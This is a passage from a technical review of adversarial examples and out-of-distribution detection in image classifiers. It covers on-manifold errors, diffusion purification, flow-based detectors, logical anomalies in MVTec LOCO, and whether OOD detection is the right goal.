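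Stutz and colleagues looked for on-manifold errors in images. They defined such an error as a changed image that the classifier gets wrong although the original class is still the most probable under the true data distribution. They trained a separate encoder and decoder for each class, encoded a test image, changed each latent coordinate by at most 0.3 and decoded the result. Each decoder covers only one class, which is meant to keep the true class unchanged. The resulting errors were harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples and involved recognisable changes, such as an 8 without its tail or a pullover without its collar.

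Stutz and colleagues then varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000. As the test error fell, on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, while the success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed. They conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are test errors found by searching for them. The evidence is strongest for the generated letters, where the manifold is known. The learned decoders sometimes produced malformed images, and the relationship was weaker for pictures of clothes.

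### Class regions that fill the space

Salvatore and colleagues argue that the off-manifold view cannot be the full explanation, because on-manifold examples exist. They look instead at the size of each class's region, defined as all images that a network assigns to the class with more than 90 per cent confidence. Starting from random noise, they adjust the pixels until the network is confident, and repeat this to collect a sample of the region. They then calculate an effective number of dimensions,

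(Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²,

where λⱼ is the sample's variance along its j-th principal direction. This number is 1 if all the variance is along one direction, and equals the number of pixel values if the variance is the same in every direction.

For the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, a class region has about 3,060 effective dimensions out of 3,072, compared with about 10 for real images of one class. A region that extends in nearly every direction is likely to pass close to any given image, including images of other classes. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional regions, though even the most robust network's regions had about 250 dimensions.

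Salvatore and colleagues also found that regions with more dimensions were closer to random starting points, but this partly follows from their method. If a region is close to every starting point, the search ends near the noise where it began, and the sample keeps the noise's full dimension. The link with robust accuracy is better evidence because it comes from a separate test, but it is still only a correlation across networks that also differ in other ways.

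The question remains open. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists the off-manifold view alongside several rival explanations, including models' nearly linear behaviour in high dimensions and their reliance on features that predict the class well but are easy to disturb.

### What projection removes

If the harmful change lies off the manifold, a defence called purification should remove it by projecting the input onto the manifold before classifying it. With PCA, projection removes changes perpendicular to the plane, as it did Pegasus's wings, but leaves changes within the plane intact. It would remove the small horse's wings and restore the right label, but it would not undo a change to the horse's size. A residual score also misses changes within the plane.

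Purifiers now usually use diffusion models, whose denoising approximates projection. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that purification moved attacked CIFAR-10 images further from the clean originals, increasing the average distance from 1.08 to 3.64. Most of this movement comes from the random noise that the purifier adds. When they held that noise fixed, purification brought slightly different versions of one photograph closer together, reducing their distance to their common centre from 1.00 to 0.24.

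Liu and Wei conclude that diffusion models compress off-manifold changes and largely preserve on-manifold ones. Similarly, the ideal denoiser removed most of Pegasus's wings but hardly changed the animal's size.

The measured protection from purification depends on the test. The purified classifier had a robust accuracy of 71.9 per cent in a common test, but only 23.7 per cent when Liu and Wei held the purifier's randomness fixed. Most of the apparent protection therefore came from randomness that hampered the attack. A real attacker could not know the random numbers in advance, so the lower figure is better read as the contribution of compression alone. That contribution grew with compression, with robust accuracies of 10.9, 23.7 and 34.9 per cent for three versions of the purifier that shrank small changes to 28, 23 and 20 per cent of their length.

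### Penalised reconstruction error

Osada, Takahashi and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-Based Penalty*, propose one detector for both OOD images and adversarial examples. It uses the flow model Glow. A flow f is exactly invertible only in theory, because computers round numbers, so f⁻¹(f(x)) differs slightly from x. If rounding causes errors e_z in the latent vector and e_x in the image, then

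‖x − f⁻¹(f(x))‖ ≤ L‖e_z‖ + ‖e_x‖,

where L is the most that f⁻¹ stretches distances near that point. Osada and colleagues argue that L is large just off the manifold, because the density falls abruptly there. Far from the manifold, they expect very small probabilities to cause larger rounding errors. The inequality is only an upper limit, so it allows a large error off the manifold but doesn't guarantee one.

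They then add a penalty for atypical inputs. The latent vector z = f(x) of a normal image should have a length close to √n, the radius of the shell where Gaussian samples concentrate. The penalty is

ξ = −sign(‖z‖ − √n) × ((‖z‖ − √n) / √n)²,

and the final score, with weight β, is

‖x − f⁻¹(z + βξ z/‖z‖)‖.

The penalty moves z towards the shell before the flow turns it back into an image, and a bigger move makes the reproduction less accurate. For CIFAR-10, √n is 55.4 and β is 50. A normal image with a latent length of 56 moves by 0.005. A typical image from the strongest PGD attack tested has a latent length of 63.9 and moves by 1.16.

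The table gives AUROC values. PGD attacks change each pixel by at most 2/256 in the mild version and 8/256 in the strong one. CW attacks limit the overall length of the change. TinyImageNet contains photographs of 200 kinds of object. The averages include other OOD sets and attacks as well.

| Normal data against anomalies | Autoencoder error | Typicality | Flow error | Flow error with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
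| CIFAR-10 against faces | 0.674 | 0.849 | 0.925 | 0.936 |
| CIFAR-10 against mild PGD | 0.507 | 0.752 | 0.917 | 0.922 |
| CIFAR-10 against strong PGD | 0.618 | 0.990 | 0.946 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10 against CW | 0.500 | 0.511 | 0.961 | 0.950 |
| CIFAR-10, average of 11 sets | 0.662 | 0.795 | 0.949 | 0.963 |
| TinyImageNet against faces | 0.149 | 0.975 | 0.467 | 0.956 |
| TinyImageNet against CW | 0.500 | 0.519 | 0.924 | 0.924 |
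| TinyImageNet, average of 10 sets | 0.460 | 0.887 | 0.799 | 0.974 |

The autoencoder barely detects most of the attacks, probably because its reconstruction errors on clean images are large enough to hide such small changes. If a clean image has a residual of length 5, a change of length 1 perpendicular to that residual raises it only to √26 = 5.10. An adversarial change can therefore point off the manifold without moving the image noticeably farther from it. A flow reproduces clean images almost exactly, so small differences in its error are easier to detect.

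Flow error and typicality complement each other. Typicality misses CW attacks because some latent coordinates become too large and others too small, which leaves the latent vector's overall length normal, but flow error detects these attacks. On TinyImageNet, flow error is worse than chance at detecting faces, and the typicality penalty compensates. On full-size ImageNet photographs, flow error works well alone and the penalty adds little.

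The tests have gaps. Osada and colleagues chose β empirically, and their main comparison omits house-number images, on which flow likelihoods fail badly. The attacks targeted only the classifier. Osada and colleagues leave on-manifold examples out of scope and acknowledge that an attack designed to produce inputs both on the manifold and typical would be difficult to detect.

### What a robust detector would have to show

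Detectors tested only against fixed attacks have often failed against attackers who know the detector. A convincing evaluation would therefore give the attacker full knowledge of the classifier and the detector, and count an attack as successful if the classifier errs and the detector raises no alarm. It would cover both on-manifold and off-manifold changes, and test whether any protection depends on randomness that only makes the attack harder.

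The main result should be the share of test images for which, under every allowed change, the system either answers correctly or raises an alarm, at a stated false-alarm rate on clean images. Testing with attacks can only give an upper limit on this share, because a stronger attack may succeed on more images, so a lower limit requires a mathematical proof.

AUROC is not enough for this purpose, even against fixed attacks. If clean and attacked images had Gaussian scores with equal spread, the AUROC of 0.922 for mild PGD would correspond to detecting only about 64 per cent of the attacks at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. An attacker who can try several times needs only one attempt to go undetected.

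## Which out-of-distribution inputs does the distinction not capture?

The terms on-manifold and off-manifold describe where an input lies relative to a learned surface. Users usually care instead about, for example, whether the input shows an unknown class, breaks a rule or will lead to a wrong decision. An input's position often reflects its meaning, as it does for a shoe among digits, but the meaning can change after a small alteration or stay the same after a large one.

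### Appearance and meaning

Ahmed and Courville (2020), in *Detecting Semantic Anomalies*, object to the common practice of training on one data set and treating another as OOD. Simple image statistics can distinguish photographs of objects from house numbers. Even two collections of similar objects differ in how people gathered and edited the pictures, and a detector may rely on these differences to separate them. Tiny ImageNet, a common OOD set for CIFAR-10, also contains dogs, cats, frogs and birds, so some of its images are semantically in-distribution.

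Shifts can be divided into semantic ones, which change something that matters for the task, and non-semantic ones, such as a different camera or image compression. On one view, a detector should flag only semantic shifts. The task determines which shifts are semantic. A kitchen with a bed in it is an anomaly for a program that classifies rooms, but a program that identifies objects should simply recognise the bed.

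Ahmed and Courville recommend leaving out one class at a time, training on the others and treating the missing class as the anomaly. All the images then come from the same dataset, so a detector can rely much less on a dataset's quirks to spot anomalies. For a harder test, they propose groups of similar ImageNet classes, such as six kinds of spider.

Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, treat appearance and meaning as separate scales. For a model trained on handwritten digits, the four combinations might look like this.

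| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Similar appearance** | In-distribution (a new handwritten 7) | Near-OOD (a handwritten letter) |
| **Different appearance** | Shifted (a 7 on a house-number plate) | Far-OOD (a shoe) |

They trained image generators to produce near-OOD and shifted images. To measure a change of meaning, they used the disagreement between several classifiers,

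I = H(average prediction) − average of H(prediction),

where H is the entropy of the class probabilities. If half of the classifiers give "cat" a probability of 1 and the other half give "dog" a probability of 1, I is log 2 = 0.69. If they all give "cat" a probability of 1, I is zero.

Leading detectors did consistently worse on the generated images than on the usual benchmarks. The new test may still be too easy, because for CIFAR-10 Mukhoti and colleagues kept only near-OOD images with a disagreement between 0.2 and 0.6. This removes the most dangerous images, which show a new class but are confidently labeled as a cat by every classifier.

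### New classes that look like known ones

A model that reproduces images of five spider species will probably reproduce images of a sixth quite well, so the new species is likely to be on the learned manifold. A latent score can detect the new species only if the latent coordinates encode the features that distinguish it from the other five. There is no general geometric rule for how far apart two classes should be. Two photographs of one species from different angles may differ more than photographs of two species in the same pose.

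Results from 2025 and 2026 differ widely between tests. Barkley and colleagues separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 well using features from a large pretrained encoder, but Yang and colleagues got poor results with such features on new classes within narrow collections, such as satellite photographs. Detectors that use only a classifier's outputs also accept many OOD images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports that, across 14 ImageNet classifiers, thresholds that accepted 95 per cent of normal images accepted over 60 per cent of OOD images on average.

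Adding a class for "anything else" helps only if its training examples resemble the foreign inputs that appear later. In the same paper, a classifier learned to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It correctly assigned bottles and cans to the extra class but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups.

### Correct parts in the wrong combination

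In a logical anomaly, each part looks normal but the combination breaks a rule. One product in the MVTec LOCO benchmark is a bottle of cherry, orange or banana juice with a matching fruit icon on its label. Three juices and three icons make nine combinations, of which only three are normal. A model that reproduces the juice and the icon independently can reproduce all nine, so the six wrong combinations leave no residual.

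Bauer concedes that an anomaly such as a bottle of cherry juice with an orange icon may leave no residual, because the repair network relies on irregularities it can recognise from nearby pixels. By Bauer's definition, the bottle lies off the manifold of normal images, and an ideal projection would have to change it. Relative to the manifold the trained network has learned, however, the bottle is an on-manifold anomaly. The distinction therefore covers it, but a latent score can detect it only if the latent coordinates encode which juice goes with which icon.

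MVTec LOCO reports logical and structural anomalies, such as scratches, separately. Zhang, Xu and Zhou (2026), in *LogiCo*, use this to compare networks that reconstruct different things. One network reconstructs the features of individual patches. Another works on components, in four steps:

1. Assign each patch to a component, such as "orange", by comparing its features with a list of component names.
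2. Replace the features of each patch with the average over its component, which keeps the arrangement of parts but removes details such as scratches.
3. During training, delete, swap, duplicate or partly erase components in this map, and teach the network to restore the original image's features.
4. Score a test image by the difference between the restored features and its actual ones.

A third network checks the map of components for wrong quantities. The table gives AUROC values and includes Dinomaly, a leading method for detecting structural defects, for comparison.

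| Method | Logical anomalies | Structural anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| Dinomaly | 0.737 | 0.930 |
| Patch network alone | 0.753 | 0.949 |
| Component network alone | 0.909 | 0.846 |
| Quantity network alone | 0.856 | 0.612 |
| All three networks | 0.965 | 0.960 |

The component network's score is itself a residual, so a logical anomaly can leave a clear residual when the model reconstructs the arrangement of parts instead of local texture. The improvement depends on extra knowledge, because someone has to name the components and the training edits resemble the rule violations in the test.

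The scores for on-manifold anomalies also work well on logical anomalies if they use suitable coordinates. *EviRef* (Huang, Cai et al., 2026) measures how much of the image each type of component covers and how pairs of components are arranged, and applies the Mahalanobis distance to both. It adds a nearest-neighbour score on features of the whole image. On VID-AD, a set of ten scenes with errors such as a wrong number of fruits, these three scores together had an AUROC of 0.889. Checking the text on labels, for example whether a rope has the colour that its label names, raised this to 0.921. PatchCore, which compares individual patches, scored 0.503, and a variational autoencoder scored 0.499.

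Checking for logical anomalies makes detection worse when the data contain none. On MVTec AD, where the defects are mostly structural, the detector in *Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion* (2026) scored 0.784 with logical checks and 0.991 without them.

### Harmless changes of lighting and camera

Dimming an image multiplies all its pixel values by the same number. If we multiply both coordinates of a point on the half circle by 0.6, its angle stays the same but it moves 0.4 away from the curve. If the angle represents the type of product, the type has not changed, but the point is now off-manifold, so reconstruction error will flag it.

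Efe and Temizel (2026), in *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, tested how changes in brightness and scale affect detectors on MVTec LOCO. They randomly left each test image unchanged, dimmed it by 20 to 60 per cent, or shrank its content by 5 to 15 per cent. Neither dimming nor shrinking adds, removes or rearranges a part.

CSAD and SALAD, two of the strongest detectors on this benchmark, score an image at least partly by its distance from normal images. Efe and Temizel instead train a classifier. A language model uses a written description of the product to propose rule violations, such as two pushpins in a compartment that should hold one. An image editor adds these violations to normal images, and the classifier learns to tell the edited images from the originals. The table shows the version trained without any dimming or shrinking.

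| Detector | Unchanged images | Same change to every image | Mixed changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSAD | 0.977 | 0.750 | 0.681 |
| SALAD | 0.964 | 0.856 | 0.623 |
| PatchCore | 0.754 | 0.683 | 0.657 |
| Classifier | 0.932 | 0.928 | 0.925 |

The middle column averages six tests, each of which applied one change to all the images. SALAD still ranks images fairly well in these tests, so most of its loss in the mixed test comes from scores that rise with the change itself. A separate threshold for each lighting condition could recover that part of the loss. Most of CSAD's loss already appears when all images share the same change, and changing the threshold can't recover it, because that doesn't change how the images are ranked.

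The classifier's stability is encouraging, but the changes were simulated, and training with other distortions, such as blur and noise, may partly explain the stability. Efe and Temizel also did not separately test real violations missing from the language model's list, a list that detectors based on distance from normal data do not need.

Another remedy is to add dimmed copies to the normal data, which extends the learned manifold to cover them. This is safe only if dimness is never a defect. It would be a bad choice for a factory that tests lamps, just as rotated copies were for transistors.

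### Overlapping distributions

Suppose a second breed of horse is on average two standard deviations taller than the ordinary breed, but has the same spread of heights and is otherwise identical. All horses of the second breed are OOD by definition, but many have a height that is common among ordinary horses. These horses are neither on-manifold nor off-manifold anomalies, because they lie inside the support of the normal data.

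With x as the standardised height, the densities are Gaussians with means 0 and 2. Dividing the second breed's density q by the ordinary breed's density p gives

q(x)/p(x) = exp(2x − 2).

This ratio rises with height, so ranking horses by height is the best possible detector. Its AUROC is 0.921, and at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate it detects 64 per cent of the second breed. A better model or a larger training set cannot improve on this, because height alone does not fully distinguish the breeds.

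The share of foreign inputs also matters. If π is that share, the odds that a horse of height x is foreign are

π/(1 − π) × exp(2x − 2).

At x = 2, the average height of the second breed, the exponential is 7.4. If one horse in a hundred is foreign, the odds that a horse of this height is foreign are about 0.07, so it is still 93 per cent likely to be ordinary.

A perfect density model of the ordinary breed is worse at detecting foreign horses than ranking by height. It gives very short horses the same scores as very tall ones, although hardly any of the short ones are foreign, and its AUROC is 0.855. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* uses the same two Gaussians to show that a worse model can be a better detector. If we move the model's mean far below zero, it fits the ordinary horses badly, but its density now falls steadily with height, so it ranks the horses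 as well as possible. We could choose that direction only because we knew the foreign horses were taller.

Several inputs from the same source are much easier to identify than a single input. The average height of ten horses varies 1/√10, or about 0.32, times as much as a single height. With a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, a test on this average would detect nearly every group of ten from the second breed.

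### Is OOD detection the right goal?

Many engineers use OOD detectors to prevent a classifier's mistakes from causing harm. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that a detector used for this purpose should identify the mistakes directly. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs it classifies correctly, and propose judging a detector by how well it rejects everything outside that scope.

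Scope differs from distribution because a classifier can be wrong on normal inputs and right on shifted ones. Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector, which flags every OOD image and no others. Across 18 tests with new classes, the median share of classification errors it caught was below 93 per cent. All the errors it missed were on normal images.

The share of a classifier's errors that an OOD detector catches depends heavily on how common images from new classes are. Suppose the classifier is wrong on 5 per cent of normal images and on every image from a new class. With 1,000 images of each kind, a perfect OOD detector catches 1,000 of 1,050 errors, or 95 per cent. With 1,000 normal images and 50 from new classes, it catches only 50 of 100.

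Rejecting shifted images that the classifier labels correctly is also a serious problem. Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 images until a classifier's accuracy had dropped by about 13 per cent, but it still labelled over 80 per cent correctly. A detector that rejected all these images as OOD would discard mostly correct answers. Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors and found that they ranked differently on OOD detection than on error detection.

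*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* makes a different objection, to the methods rather than the goal. Feature-based detectors measure whether an input's features are unusual, and output-based detectors measure whether the classifier is uncertain between known classes, but neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution. For example, an ordinary ImageNet photograph that shows several objects can make a classifier uncertain because more than one label fits. Output-based scores separated such photographs from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

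Detection and robustness can conflict. The same paper compared a normally trained classifier with one trained to be uncertain on a set of outlier images. The second was better at detecting most new classes, but its accuracy on images with harmless changes was over 10 per cent lower.

Guérin and colleagues' objection is convincing when the only aim is to stop wrong labels. It does not apply to a factory inspection system that has no classifier to check. Unfamiliar inputs can also matter when the label is right. Ahmed and Courville note that biologists want to discover new species, so detecting them is a goal in itself. They also describe a self-driving car that meets an unfamiliar vehicle with unusual dynamics. The car may correctly label it "vehicle" but could still make a dangerous decision if it predicts the vehicle's movements from those of familiar ones.

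A correct answer on an unfamiliar input is also weaker evidence of reliability than a correct answer on a normal one. Engineers can measure a classifier's error rate on held-out normal data, but that rate may not hold for a new kind of input. Flagging such an input alerts the user to this. Engineers who want both kinds of protection can use one detector for unfamiliar inputs and another for likely errors, though both will raise some false alarms.

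### The choice of normal data

The half-circle example showed that whether an anomaly is on-manifold or off-manifold depends on the model. It also depends on the model's training data, even if we fix the number of latent coordinates. An autoencoder trained on the whole circle reproduces the lowest point perfectly, so that point is an on-manifold anomaly if only the upper half counts as normal.

Large pretrained models are deliberately trained on varied data, so they can represent many inputs that a particular user would consider anomalous. An autoencoder trained only on cats may reproduce dogs badly, while one trained on millions of varied photographs should reproduce both well. The second model's residual can reveal an image unlike any ordinary photograph, but not a dog among cats. To detect the dog, the user has to define normal separately by giving the detector examples of cats.

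Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, studied a related problem with classifiers. They took encoders pretrained on ImageNet, trained only a final layer to classify CIFAR-100, and used the highest class probability as the score. One OOD set contained 30 ImageNet classes, so the encoders had already learned from similar images. The other, a resized version of the scene collection LSUN, was unlike the pretraining data. The table gives AUROC values for MoCo v2, which learns without class labels, and for the supervised encoder, which uses them.

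| Encoder | Classes familiar from pretraining | Unfamiliar scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.800 | 0.741 |
| MoCo v2 | 0.492 | 0.689 |

Familiar classes were harder to detect than unfamiliar scenes for MoCo v2 but easier for the supervised encoder, so learning from a foreign class does not by itself make it undetectable. Miyai and colleagues attribute the difference to how the encoders arrange their features. Training with labels gathers each class into a compact group that tends to stay outside the regions of the CIFAR-100 classes, while training without labels spreads the classes out, so some foreign images fall inside those regions. This is only indirect evidence about manifolds, because the experiment measured class probabilities rather than reconstruction.

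One solution is to ignore the classifier's decision boundaries and measure the distance from a new image's features to those of the normal images. SubspaceAD also uses a broadly trained encoder but fits its PCA plane only to features of flawless products. In both methods, the pretrained model computes the features, and the user's own images determine what is normal. If those images contain only cats, a dog can be an anomaly even though the encoder was trained on thousands of dogs.
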